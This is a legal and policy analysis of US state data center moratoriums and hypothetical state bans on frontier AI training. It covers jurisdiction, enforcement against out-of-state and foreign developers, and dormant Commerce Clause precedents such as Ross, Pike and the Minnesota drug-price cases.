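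Many of the 40 local measures were milder than a ban, although Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The most common kind, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. Others required voters to approve large projects or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, forbids data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. It lasts ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it. No state held a statewide vote, because a proposal in Ohio failed to qualify for the ballot.

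Local governments have less power than states because they can do only what state law allows. Officials in Hill County, Texas, withdrew a moratorium after developers sued, according to Fox 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. The head of another Texas county's government told residents that the county had no authority to stop development of any kind. Many states also protect vested rights, which let a builder who already has approval go ahead even if the rules later change.

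### Whom a moratorium binds

A moratorium binds anyone who wants to build a data center in the state, wherever they are based. Amazon is based in Washington State but has more than a dozen hyperscale data centers in two Oregon counties, and Kotek's directive applies to its expansion plans as it would to an Oregon company's. The applicant is often a property developer that plans to rent the building to someone else. In that case, an AI company that hoped to use the building loses it but has no duty under the moratorium.

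A data center moratorium is much easier to enforce than a training ban. To enforce a training ban, a state would have to learn that a training run was happening, show that it was above the compute threshold, and take the developer to court. Under a moratorium, officials only have to withhold approval, and a builder who wants to challenge them has to sue. A builder who went ahead without permits would be easy to catch, because nobody can hide a hyperscale data center from its neighbors or the utility that supplies it.

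Builders might try to stay under the limit by splitting a project into smaller pieces. New York's order partly prevents this by treating buildings on the same or adjoining sites as one data center, but it would not cover two 49-megawatt buildings in different towns.

A single building of that size could be enough to train a frontier model. Suppose each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A 49-megawatt data center could run 35,000 chips, for a total of 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB-53, in about 83 days. A 19-megawatt data center, too small for even the New York bill to cover, would need about seven months. A moratorium therefore does not keep frontier training out of the state, though it can still disrupt the plans of the leading companies, which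 want much larger sites.

State moratoriums on data centers place almost no limits on existing ones. Owners can usually replace old chips with more efficient ones and get more computation from the same electricity supply. Owners may also gain from a moratorium, since the National Law Review reports early signs that data centers with power and full approval are becoming more valuable as new ones become harder to build. A company in New York can rent computing from a data center in Virginia, and a builder can take a new project to another state. Developers can still release their models in New York, wherever they train them.

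### Electricity bills and AI oversight

The officials who imposed these moratoriums have seldom said that they want to slow AI. When Hochul announced her order, she said that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" and also mentioned water supplies and noise. The environmental review she ordered will cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, but not what the models inside the data centers can do. Her exemption for Empire AI, which she founded, is further evidence that she has no general objection to AI research.

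Voters' concerns about data centers are hard to separate from their concerns about AI. Mother Jones quotes an organizer in Florida who heard about utility bills and data centers at almost every door. It also cites a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, the poll cannot show how many people were worried about the technology itself.

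The motive for a moratorium determines when it ends. If the problem is electricity bills, a state can make data centers pay for the power lines and generation they need, then let construction resume. The richest AI companies could probably afford those terms. A campaigner who fears superintelligence would have gained a delay of a year or so, after which the state would require data centers to be cleaner and quieter but would not limit what companies train in them.

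Some policy researchers doubt that moratoriums are the right tool even for local problems. In the Brookings Institution article *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West stress the need to hold companies accountable. The objection in their title is reasonable, because a moratorium by itself creates no lasting duties. When it expires, builders face the same rules as before unless the state has written better ones in the meantime.

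The New York bill's sponsors included permanent rules in the bill alongside the pause. Senator Kristen Gonzalez says in a New York State Senate release that the state needs a "comprehensive plan" and that the pause gives communities a voice in it. According to a summary Kelles published through the New York State Assembly (2026), large data centers would have to pay for the new infrastructure that serves them, disclose their expected power and water use, hold public hearings and invest in the towns where they build. Those with a peak demand of 5 megawatts or more would have to get at least 90% of their power from renewable sources by 2040.

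That is a good defense of the bill, but not of Hochul's order, which is the measure in force. Under the order, agencies are to study the industry and consider new charges, while most of the binding rules are left for later. The regulator must publish proposals on grid connections by February 12, 2027, and Hochul plans to seek legislation on tax incentives and infrastructure costs in the 2027 session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

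Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the sponsors of the New Mexico moratorium, told KRWG that politicians who helped bring Project Jupiter to the state now support a pause. She suspects they will use it to weaken the regulations that follow.

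## Whom does a state ban cover, and how can it be enforced against them?

A state ban binds a developer in practice only if its wording covers what the developer did, a court in the state has jurisdiction over the developer, and the state can collect a penalty or enforce an order. All three conditions usually hold for a company that trains models inside the state, but a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights online can probably contest any of them successfully.

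Suppose that a fictional state, Franklin, enacts a training ban of one sentence: no person may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $50 million and an injunction, and a manager who knowingly breaks the ban commits a felony. Six developers want to know whether the ban applies to them:

- a company that trains in Franklin
- a company with its headquarters in Franklin that trains in Virginia
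- a Texas company that trains in Texas and sells subscriptions to people in Franklin
- a Chinese laboratory that trains in China and publishes its weights for anyone to download
- a private university that trains a very large model on its campus in Franklin
- a Franklin resident who downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it

A developer might also argue that the ban violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, but assume for now that it is valid.

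### Where the forbidden act has to happen

Franklin's legislators did not specify where training must take place for the ban to apply. Courts in most states presume that a statute applies only inside the state's borders unless the legislature clearly meant it to go further. Under that presumption, the ban covers the company that trains in Franklin but not the Texas company or the Chinese laboratory.

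The company headquartered in Franklin is a harder case. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), which concerned Oracle instructors who lived in other states. The court applied California's overtime rules to the days they had worked in California. But it would not apply a California unfair competition law to unpaid overtime in other states, even though Oracle had made its decision about overtime mostly at its headquarters, then in California. By analogy, an executive who decides in Franklin to train a model in Virginia does not break Franklin's ban.

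But people can run AI training from a distance. Engineers in Franklin might write the code, start the run and correct it for months, while only the chips are in Virginia. A court could reasonably find that the training took place in Franklin. Legislators could avoid the dispute by forbidding anyone in the state to train such a model or to direct training of one that takes place elsewhere.

A training run can also use data centers in several states at once. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), Illinois's Supreme Court held that a consumer fraud law applied only if the events at issue had happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. If courts read training bans the same way, a run spread evenly over five states might fall outside the bans of all five.

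### The tests in New York, California and Texas

| Law | Required link to the state | Size test | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, final | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Exempts academic research by accredited colleges in New York |
| California SB-53 | None stated | Same as New York | No exemption |
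| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Doing or advertising business in Texas, making a product or service that residents use, or developing or deploying AI there | None | No general exemption |

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which became the final RAISE Act, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so it probably covers a Texas company that sells subscriptions in New York, wherever the company trained the model. The company could avoid the act by keeping its largest model out of New York and selling New Yorkers a smaller one trained to imitate it. The original act covered these "distilled" models, as MultiState points out, but the final one does not.

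California's statute has no such clause, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), so a court would have to decide how far the presumption limits the law. A company could argue that it trains its models and writes its safety framework entirely outside California. The state would answer that the company supplies the models to Californians. The question may never reach a court, because most of the industry's largest companies are based in California.

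As written, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has the broadest coverage. Its definition of a developer includes anyone whose system is "given" to people in Texas, so free downloads count. However, the attorney general cannot collect a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, so if a company only trains a forbidden system in Texas, the state could probably seek at most an injunction. Even after deployment, the company has 60 days from the attorney general's notice to cure the violation.

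The Texas act has no compute or revenue test, so it applies to a student's project as well as to a frontier model. The revenue tests in New York and California include affiliates' worldwide revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a foreign conglomerate could qualify as a large developer. A company that trains a frontier model but falls below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, but both states' main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

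New York's exemption for universities covers only accredited colleges in New York, and only for academic research, so a Massachusetts university that released a frontier model to New Yorkers could not use it. Franklin's ban has no exemption, so it covers the private university. A public university in Franklin might not be covered, because courts often read the word "person" in a statute as excluding the state itself. New York's definition of a person supports the same reading, since it ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

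Franklin's wording also leaves unclear whether the computation used to train a model counts against the resident who fine-tunes it. Suppose she downloads a model with a trillion parameters that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it on ten million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, she adds 6 × 10^19 operations. Eight chips that each do 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about five hours. If the ban counts only her own computation, she has used less than a millionth of the limit, but if it counts everything that went into the finished model, she has broken the law.

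The New York and California laws count the total computing power used to make the finished model, but they apply only to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough to cross the threshold. This appears to exclude the resident. Franklin's legislators would need to add a similar condition to avoid making hobbyists felons.

### Which developers a court can bind

The state also needs a court with personal jurisdiction, meaning the power to bind a particular defendant. The Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee limits this power, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) is the leading recent explanation of those limits.

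A state's courts can hear any claim against a defendant who is "at home" there, even one about events abroad. People are at home in the state where they live. A company is normally at home both where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business. Franklin's courts can therefore bind the resident, the university and the company with its headquarters there. Delaware's courts have the same power over the many large American companies incorporated in that state, but that power would not by itself make a Delaware training ban apply to training elsewhere.

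A state's courts have less power over defendants from outside the state. Such a defendant must have deliberately made contact with the state, for example by doing business there, and the claim must "arise out of or relate to" that contact. The company that trains in Franklin meets this test wherever it is based, because the training is both its contact with the state and the violation.

In the Montana case, Markkaya Gullett died when her Ford Explorer rolled into a ditch near her home. Ford had designed the car in Michigan, built it in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington State, and argued that Montana's courts therefore had no power over it. All eight justices who took part rejected that argument, because Ford had advertised, sold and repaired the same model in Montana for years and the accident had killed a Montana resident there. Gullett's estate did not have to prove that Ford's business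 in Montana had led her to buy the car.

The justices contrasted this with *Bristol-Myers Squibb* (2017), in which people from other states sued a drug company in California over a pill they had neither bought nor taken there. California's courts could not hear their claims, even though the company sold the same pill to Californians.

The Texas company could rely on this contrast. It does business in Franklin, but Franklin's complaint is about a training run in Texas, and Franklin can seek its penalty without showing that the model hurt anyone there. Franklin could reply that the company trained the model partly to sell it to Franklin's residents. The company probably has the better argument, because it could have done the same training without any customers in Franklin.

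The result would be different if Franklin had instead banned selling its residents access to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each sale in Franklin would then be a violation, and the claim would arise directly from the company's business in the state. A legislature that wants to reach developers elsewhere should therefore write a release ban, although the Constitution may still limit the ban's reach.

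The *Ford* ruling left open when online business is enough to give a state's courts jurisdiction over an out-of-state seller. The justices declined to address internet sales, though they thought Ford very different from a hypothetical retired man in Maine who carves decoys and sells them through a website. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, took up the question in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc.* (2025).

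Brandon Briskin used his phone in California to buy athletic wear from an online store. He alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that handled the store's payments, secretly put tracking software on his phone and sold the information it gathered. Shopify argued that it operated everywhere and had not singled out California, where only 8% of its merchants were. The court disagreed, because Shopify knew the phone was in California, had chosen to do business there, and faced a claim about that business. The judges reasoned that if a company had to treat a state differently from others before its courts could hear such a claim, the company could direct its business at all 50 states and escape this kind of jurisdiction in every one.

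The court kept an older rule that a website people in a state can merely view is not enough for jurisdiction there, and that "something more" is required. A company that sells AI subscriptions usually passes that test easily, because it takes payments from its customers, generally knows where they are, and could refuse to serve them. The Chinese laboratory has a better defense if it only posts weights for download, because it may never learn who took them. If it also sold people in Franklin access to the model on its own servers, it would lose that defense, at least for claims about those sales.

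The attorneys general of 30 states, including California, New York and Illinois, supported Briskin's right to sue in California. The ruling alarmed others, and a post on Eric Goldman's blog was titled *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases* describes the ruling as a dramatic expansion of jurisdiction in the Ninth Circuit, because it overruled earlier decisions there. But Franklin could not rely on the ruling, because a state normally enforces its own statutes in its own courts, and the only federal court those courts have to follow on constitutional questions is the Supreme Court.

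Franklin might be able to get jurisdiction over AI companies by consent. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), a divided Supreme Court let Pennsylvania treat a railroad's registration to do business in the state as consent to be sued there on any claim. Franklin could require AI companies to register on the same terms before they sell to its residents. But one justice in the majority suspected that such laws interfere too much with interstate trade.

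A state largely cannot enforce its ban against public universities in other states. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a state is immune from private lawsuits in another state's courts unless it consents. A public university that counts as part of its state would probably claim the same immunity against Franklin's attorney general.

### Collecting penalties and enforcing orders

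If a developer has a data center, an office or a bank account in Franklin, a judgment from Franklin's courts is usually enough. Officials can seize the property and collect money that local customers owe the company. If the company ignores an injunction, the court can fine it for contempt and jail managers who are in the state.

If the developer has nothing in Franklin, the state needs help from courts elsewhere. Article IV of the Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the judgments of the others. If a Franklin court with jurisdiction orders the Texas company to pay an injured customer $5 million, Texas courts must help collect the money, even if they would have rejected the claim themselves.

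This rule has an exception for penal judgments. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court distinguished laws that punish an offense against the public from laws that compensate an injured person. A civil fine can be penal in this sense even if nobody has committed a crime. In 1888 the Court refused to help Wisconsin collect penalties from a Louisiana insurance company that had failed to file annual reports with Wisconsin. In 2011, Nevada's Supreme Court declined to enforce a California judgment that fined a billboard company for breaking Oakland's rules.

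Franklin's $50 million penalty looks penal by this standard. So do the main fines in the New York and California frontier AI laws, which the attorney general seeks for the state and which don't compensate victims. It is not always clear which judgments are penal, and states have had to honor one another's tax judgments since 1935. A legislature could make its judgments easier to collect in other states by letting injured people sue for compensation, but an illegal training run may not have injured anyone.

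Injunctions are also hard to enforce outside the state. Courts elsewhere generally have to treat Franklin's decision as final between the parties, but each state uses its own methods of enforcement. A Texas judge would probably be reluctant to shut down a Texas data center to carry out Franklin's policy.

Criminal charges are a personal threat to managers, but mostly to those who have worked in Franklin. The Constitution requires a state to hand over anyone who has been charged with a crime in another state and fled, and since *Puerto Rico v. Branstad* (1987) federal courts can order a governor to comply. Texas would therefore have to return a manager who ran the training in Franklin and then moved to Texas. This duty doesn't cover a manager who had never been to Franklin, because the Supreme Court held in *Hyatt v. Corkran* (1903) that only someone who was in the state at the time of the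 crime can have fled from it. Most states have adopted a uniform law under which a governor may surrender a person who committed the crime from outside the state bringing the charges, but doesn't have to.

Governors sometimes refuse extradition requests. In February 2025, Governor Hochul declined to extradite a New York doctor whom Louisiana had charged with prescribing abortion pills to someone there. A Texas judge ordered the same doctor to pay $100,000 in penalties, but a New York county clerk refused to file the judgment, citing a state law that shields such doctors. A state that wanted to attract AI developers could pass a similar law to shield them. Even then, the manager would have to stay out of Franklin to avoid arrest.

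Franklin has even less power to enforce its ban against the Chinese laboratory. Courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's penalties. Franklin would have to request extradition through the federal government, and extradition treaties normally cover only conduct that both countries treat as a crime. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. Franklin could take property that the laboratory owned in the state or payments that customers there owed it, but a laboratory that gives its weights away may have neither.

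The state could instead act against the website that hosts the weights. The New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (A 3356, 2025) would require a license from a platform that hosts the public code of a high-risk system, because the bill treats that platform as the system's operator. A state can reach an American platform's assets, and the platform can block downloads from within the state, although it might claim protection under a federal law that limits websites' liability for what their users post.

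Blocking downloads works only while few people have copies. The bill uses the term "uncontained" for code that so many people have copied that controlling it is practically impossible, and it would require officials to write rules to prevent systems from reaching that point. Those rules would probably come too late for a popular model, whose weights may be on thousands of computers within a day of release.

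### The six developers compared

The table applies Franklin's ban, as written, to each of the six.

| Developer | Does the wording cover it? | Can a Franklin court bind it? | Can Franklin enforce a judgment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains in Franklin | Yes | Yes | Yes, against property and staff there | Bound |
| Based in Franklin, trains in Virginia | **Uncertain**: depends on how much of the work happens in Franklin | Yes | Yes | **Uncertain** |
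| Trains in Texas, sells in Franklin | Probably not | **Uncertain** for claims about training; probably yes for claims about sales | Only against money or property in Franklin | Probably not bound |
| Trains in China, publishes weights | Probably not | **Uncertain**, but probably not | Hardly at all | Not bound in practice |
| Private university in Franklin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bound |
| Resident who fine-tunes a downloaded model | **Uncertain**: depends on whose computation counts | Yes | Yes, if anyone finds out | **Uncertain** |

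If Franklin added a release ban, the Texas company's position would depend largely on how much it earned in Franklin. It could block customers there and avoid the state's courts. The Supreme Court has long recognized this option for companies that find the risk of lawsuits in a state too great. If the company kept selling in Franklin and refused to pay a penalty, the state could seize its income from local customers. The company might give up a state with a million people to keep its largest model on sale elsewhere, but leaving California, with nearly 40 million, would be much harder.

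## Can one state forbid development that happens in another?

A state probably cannot forbid AI training that takes place entirely in another state, though the Supreme Court has never settled the question. It has much more freedom to forbid training inside its own borders, or to stop companies from selling its residents models trained elsewhere. The main limit comes from the Commerce Clause of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not interfere too much with that trade, even when Congress has passed no law about it. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

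### Discrimination, control and burden

A state may not favor its own businesses over competitors from other states. The US Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the leading recent case, places this rule at the "very core" of the doctrine. A court will strike down a discriminatory law unless the state proves that the law serves a legitimate local purpose and that no evenhanded measure would serve it. For example, New Jersey could not close its landfills to other states' garbage. Even a law that never mentions other states can be discriminatory if in practice it shuts out their products to benefit local ones.

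Courts have also struck down laws that control business in other states. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court invalidated a Connecticut law that required out-of-state beer merchants to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighboring states. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), it struck down an Illinois law that let the state review corporate takeover offers, even for share sales wholly outside Illinois. The majority found that the law burdened interstate trade too heavily. Only four justices thought that Illinois could not directly regulate such sales between people with no connection to the state.

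*Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) sets the test for such burdens. A law that treats everyone alike is valid unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Courts also consider whether the state could have achieved its aim with less effect on trade. In *Pike*, the Supreme Court ruled against Arizona, which had ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state. Complying would have required a $200,000 packing plant that the company did not need.

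Judges find this balancing difficult because they have to compare unlike things, such as profits and public safety. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer on the panel in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, says judges look for red flags, such as a severe burden with a far-fetched justification. (The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, invests in AI companies.) His example is Iowa's ban on 65-foot trailers, which were standard in other Midwestern states. Truckers had to drive around Iowa or move their loads to smaller trucks, and the Supreme Court did not believe the ban made roads safer.

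### Why California could ban other states' pork

In 2018 about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12. It forbids the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up or turn around freely, or from those pigs' immediate offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost of complying fell on businesses elsewhere. Two farming organizations estimated that the rule would raise farmers' production costs by 9.2%, and sued. They lost in the US Supreme Court by five votes to four.

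The farmers did not claim discrimination, because the rule applied equally to California's own pig farmers. They argued that *Healy* and two older cases almost always forbid a law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. All nine justices rejected that argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the older cases concerned price rules designed to take away outsiders' competitive advantages. He added that many state laws, perhaps most, change behavior elsewhere. For example, people move to escape income taxes, and environmental rules can determine where a company builds a factory.

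The farmers also failed under *Pike*, but the justices disagreed about why.

| Justices | Can courts weigh economic burdens against moral and health benefits? | Did the farmers describe a substantial burden on interstate trade? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Six justices thought that courts could weigh a law's burden against its benefits, and five thought that Proposition 12's burden was substantial, but only four thought both. Those four would have sent the case back to a lower court to do the weighing, rather than strike down Proposition 12 themselves.

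An AI developer could therefore still win a *Pike* case but would face an awkward precedent. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan reasoned that farmers could give all their pigs more space, keep a separate supply for California, or leave the California market. In their view, the Constitution does not protect a company's preferred way of doing business. Mezzina says lower courts may have to treat this reasoning as controlling because it decided the case, even though five justices disagreed with its conclusion.

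In a footnote to the ruling, Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar*, where Illinois had directly regulated outsiders' transactions, from Proposition 12, which covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. He did not decide whether the limit on that kind of direct regulation comes from the Commerce Clause or another part of the Constitution. He also left open whether a state can regulate what a company does elsewhere if the company has a connection with the state, such as customers there. A state's ban on training in other states would raise that question.

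### Drug prices in Maryland and Minnesota

Two federal appeals courts have stopped states from regulating drug sales outside their borders, one before *Ross* and one after it. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit ruled against a Maryland law on excessive price increases for generic drugs. Minnesota later passed a nearly identical law, and the Eighth Circuit found it likely to be unconstitutional in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025). The O'Neill Institute, a health law center at Georgetown University, calls the Minnesota decision one of the first major appellate rulings on extraterritorial laws since *Ross*.

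Minnesota limited how much a manufacturer could raise the price of a generic drug that reached a consumer in the state. But manufacturers mostly sell to national wholesalers, and the three largest are not Minnesota companies. The state conceded that it would penalize a Colorado manufacturer for charging a New Jersey distributor too much if the drugs later ended up in Minnesota. The judges held that the law controlled the price of a sale made entirely outside Minnesota. They compared it to the law in *Edgar* and said that the manufacturers did not have to show discrimination.

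The Eighth Circuit refused to reconsider the pause on Minnesota's drug price law (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause*, 2025). In November 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against the trade association's members over sales outside Minnesota (*Order and Final Judgment*, 2025). The state can still enforce it over sales inside Minnesota.

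A state that wanted to ban training in other states could argue that these cases are only about prices, which *Ross* treated as a special problem. That is a fair reading of the Minnesota ruling, which refers repeatedly to price control. But it would be strange if a state were barred from limiting the price of a product sold in Colorado but free to forbid a Colorado company to make it.

### Florida's ban on cultivated meat

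Florida's ban on cultivated meat is a good test of how courts treat a ban on a product made elsewhere. Cultivated meat is grown from animal cells in a factory, without slaughtering an animal. Since July 2024, Florida has banned selling it in the state or making it there for sale, with a penalty of up to 60 days in jail. Upside Foods, a California company with federal approval to sell cultivated chicken, sued. Its lawyers at the Institute for Justice say that no company makes cultivated meat in Florida, and that Governor Ron DeSantis announced the ban behind a sign reading "Save Our Beef".

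Florida's ban applies to everyone, wherever they are based, but Judge Mark Walker let Upside's claim go ahead in the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He thought it plausible that the ban was meant to protect Florida's ranchers and farmers and that it discriminated in practice by keeping out a product made only in other states. He distinguished cases in which other courts had upheld California's ban on foie gras from force-fed birds and Illinois's ban on slaughtering horses for human consumption, because no local industry had stood to gain from those bans.

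Walker's order left open whether the Florida ban is valid. At that stage he had to assume Upside's allegations were true, and the company has yet to prove that its chicken competes with ordinary meat. He did not apply the *Pike* test because he had already found the discrimination claim plausible.

In March 2026 Upside lost an appeal over a separate claim that federal poultry law displaces the ban (National Law Review, *11th Circuit Holds that Florida Ban on Cultivated Meat Not Preempted*, 2026). Its Commerce Clause claim survived, but by July Florida officials were asking Walker to dismiss it (National Law Review, *Florida Officials Urge Federal Judge to Dismiss Constitutional Challenge to Cultivated-Meat Ban*, 2026). A federal judge in Texas has let a similar claim against that state's ban proceed (Institute for Justice, *Federal Judge Grants Early Win in Challenge to Texas Ban*, 2026).

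An exemption can also make a law discriminatory. Proposition 12 is back in court because it appears to let federally inspected slaughterhouses in California sell noncompliant pork. Triumph Foods, a Missouri meatpacker, says this puts slaughterhouses in other states at a disadvantage. A judge let that claim proceed, according to The New Lede's *Court narrows meat industry lawsuit over California’s animal welfare law*, although California says no one has shown that such a sale took place.

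The college exemption in New York's final RAISE Act may have the same weakness, because colleges in other states could argue that its text discriminates against them. New York could not defend the exemption just by saying that universities are nonprofits, since the Supreme Court applied the rule against such discrimination to a nonprofit summer camp in Maine in 1997. Legislators could solve the problem by exempting academic research everywhere.

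### A ban on training inside the state

A ban on AI training inside the state is the easiest kind to defend under the dormant Commerce Clause. If the fictional state of Franklin enacted one, it would be regulating people and equipment in its own territory, as states ordinarily do. The ban would restrict Franklin's own data centers, so it would be hard to portray as protecting local companies from outsiders. Illinois's ban on horse slaughter is a useful precedent because it also stopped a kind of production inside the state.

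A developer could still bring a *Pike* claim. It might argue that the ban has almost no local benefit, because the developer would do the same training in Virginia and the people of Franklin would be in just as much danger. Pause campaigners would find that hard to answer as a matter of policy. In court, however, the argument also helps Franklin, because if the developer can easily train in Virginia, the ban does not burden interstate trade much.

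Franklin's law would be slightly harder to defend if it also forbade people in the state to direct training done elsewhere. It would still regulate work that engineers and managers did in Franklin. But if it covered any company with its headquarters there, even when the whole training team worked in Virginia, a court might reasonably conclude that Franklin was regulating work done in Virginia.

### A ban on selling models in the state

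Proposition 12 is a strong precedent for a ban on selling a model in Franklin, wherever its developer trained it. In both cases the seller breaks the law only by selling inside the state. The farmers in *Ross* conceded that a state may bar goods made in ways it considers immoral, such as with child labor. They also accepted that states may act on health risks that scientists do not fully understand. Franklin's interest would be more direct than California's interest in the living conditions of pigs in Iowa, because Franklin's own residents would be using the model.

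A sales ban in a large state could lead companies to stop training the forbidden models altogether, but that would not necessarily make the ban invalid. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Barrett, objected that if the size of California's market counted against its laws, voters in small states would have more power over sales in their own state than voters in large ones.

Discrimination is a greater danger for a sales ban than for a training ban, because in most states every forbidden model would come from somewhere else. That does not by itself invalidate the ban. Maryland had no oil producers of its own when the Supreme Court upheld its ban on producers running gas stations, in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). But if Franklin had a large call center industry and its governor signed the ban while promising to save local call centers from AI, a developer could make much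 the same argument as Upside. A legislature worried about catastrophes should say so and keep protection for local businesses out of the bill.

The ban's wording matters most when a developer publishes its weights. Mezzina contrasts Proposition 12 with a hypothetical law that would forbid raising pigs inhumanely if their meat later reached California. He thinks such a law would raise serious questions because it would regulate the farm instead of the sale. Franklin's ban would raise the same questions if it punished a Texas developer whenever somebody else brought the developer's weights into the state.

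New York's RAISE Act comes close to forbidding development in other states, because it covers models that operate even partly in New York. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, object that a developer could be liable there without having dealt with a New York company. They were writing about the original act, but the final version keeps that wording. A sales ban would be legally safer if it covered only people who themselves offered the model in the state.

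### A ban on training anywhere

A ban on training anywhere by companies that do business in Franklin is by far the weakest of the three. Allon Kedem, another lawyer on a16z's panel, thinks a state would be vulnerable if it forbade a company from doing something elsewhere merely because the company was registered or had employees in the state. The Minnesota case supports this. The drug makers held Minnesota licenses and their products reached Minnesota patients, yet the state could not regulate their sales in other states.

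Franklin's best reply is that *Edgar* concerned people with no connection to Illinois, while a company with thousands of customers in Franklin has a strong connection to the state. It could add that a catastrophe caused by a model trained in Texas would also harm people outside Texas. A state can sometimes punish people for acts elsewhere that harm its residents. But as *Ross* describes the rule, the person must have intended the harm, and the harm must have happened. A developer that has just finished a training run usually hasn't intended or caused any harm in Franklin.

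The legislature might try to present the same ban as a condition of entering its market, so that no company that trains above the limit anywhere may sell anything in Franklin. The violation would then be a sale within the state, as it is under Proposition 12. But Proposition 12 depends on how farmers produced the pork being sold, while Franklin's law could stop a company from selling accounting software because it trained an unrelated model in Texas. A court would probably treat the law as a punishment for the training. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court said that a state may not use economic sanctions to change a company's lawful conduct in other states.

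The ban would face legal trouble even if the Supreme Court abandoned the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine some justices dislike. William Jay, the third member of the panel, points to the Constitution's guarantee of due process. He imagines Idaho fining people who travel from Virginia to England, drink a pint and eat stinky cheese. Idaho has no connection with the trip, so it has no right to punish anyone for it. Franklin would have some connection with the companies it regulated, but little with the training.

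These lawyers are not neutral. Kedem filed a brief for the drug industry in *Ross*, supporting the farmers. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota lists a William M. Jay, apparently the same lawyer, as counsel for the drug makers in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2023). Even so, Kedem acknowledges that courts may keep a broadly worded state law constitutional by reading it to apply only inside the state.

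### Can developers adapt to each state?

Perault and Ramaswamy, who work for Andreessen Horowitz, argue for tight limits on state AI laws. The firm would gain from such limits because the companies it invests in would have fewer rules to follow. Perault and Ramaswamy think Congress should govern the national AI market and states should punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, within their borders. They do not think Congress's failure to act gives a state the power to regulate the whole country.

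Perault and Ramaswamy's best argument is that AI developers lack the choices that pig farmers had. Farmers can leave the California market or keep a separate supply for it. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot keep them out of any state, and no developer can test a model's safety for New York alone. Farmers can also pass on some of their costs, while many AI products are free. Perault and Ramaswamy say the burden is heaviest for startups and open-source developers, which cannot absorb the cost as easily as large companies.

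The point about published weights is strong, but the others are weaker. Companies that offer free chatbots usually sell subscriptions as well. Testing a model once for all states is also cheaper than testing it separately for each one. Few startups train models with more than 10^26 operations, so a ban above that threshold would mostly affect them by denying them other companies' models. Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that state laws bring much safety, but they object mainly to paperwork, and a release ban would at least keep a dangerous model off the local market.

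Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, also favors tight limits, through an "obstruction doctrine". According to Perault, who moderated a16z's panel, Frazier puts more weight on the rule against extraterritorial laws and bases it partly on constitutional principles outside the Commerce Clause. This kind of argument has an advantage over *Pike* because judges don't have to decide how much safety is worth. If every state is sovereign in its own territory, Franklin has no more right to forbid training in Texas than Texas has to require it in Franklin. But the argument is weak against a sales ban, because the sale takes place in Franklin.

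*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, takes the opposite view and criticizes President Trump's plan to challenge state AI laws in court. It begins with *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, in which a federal court struck down a New York law on sexual material online. Website owners then had no good way to tell which visitors were in New York, so they would have had to follow New York's rules everywhere. Today a company can usually locate its users, check their identities and switch features on or off by state.

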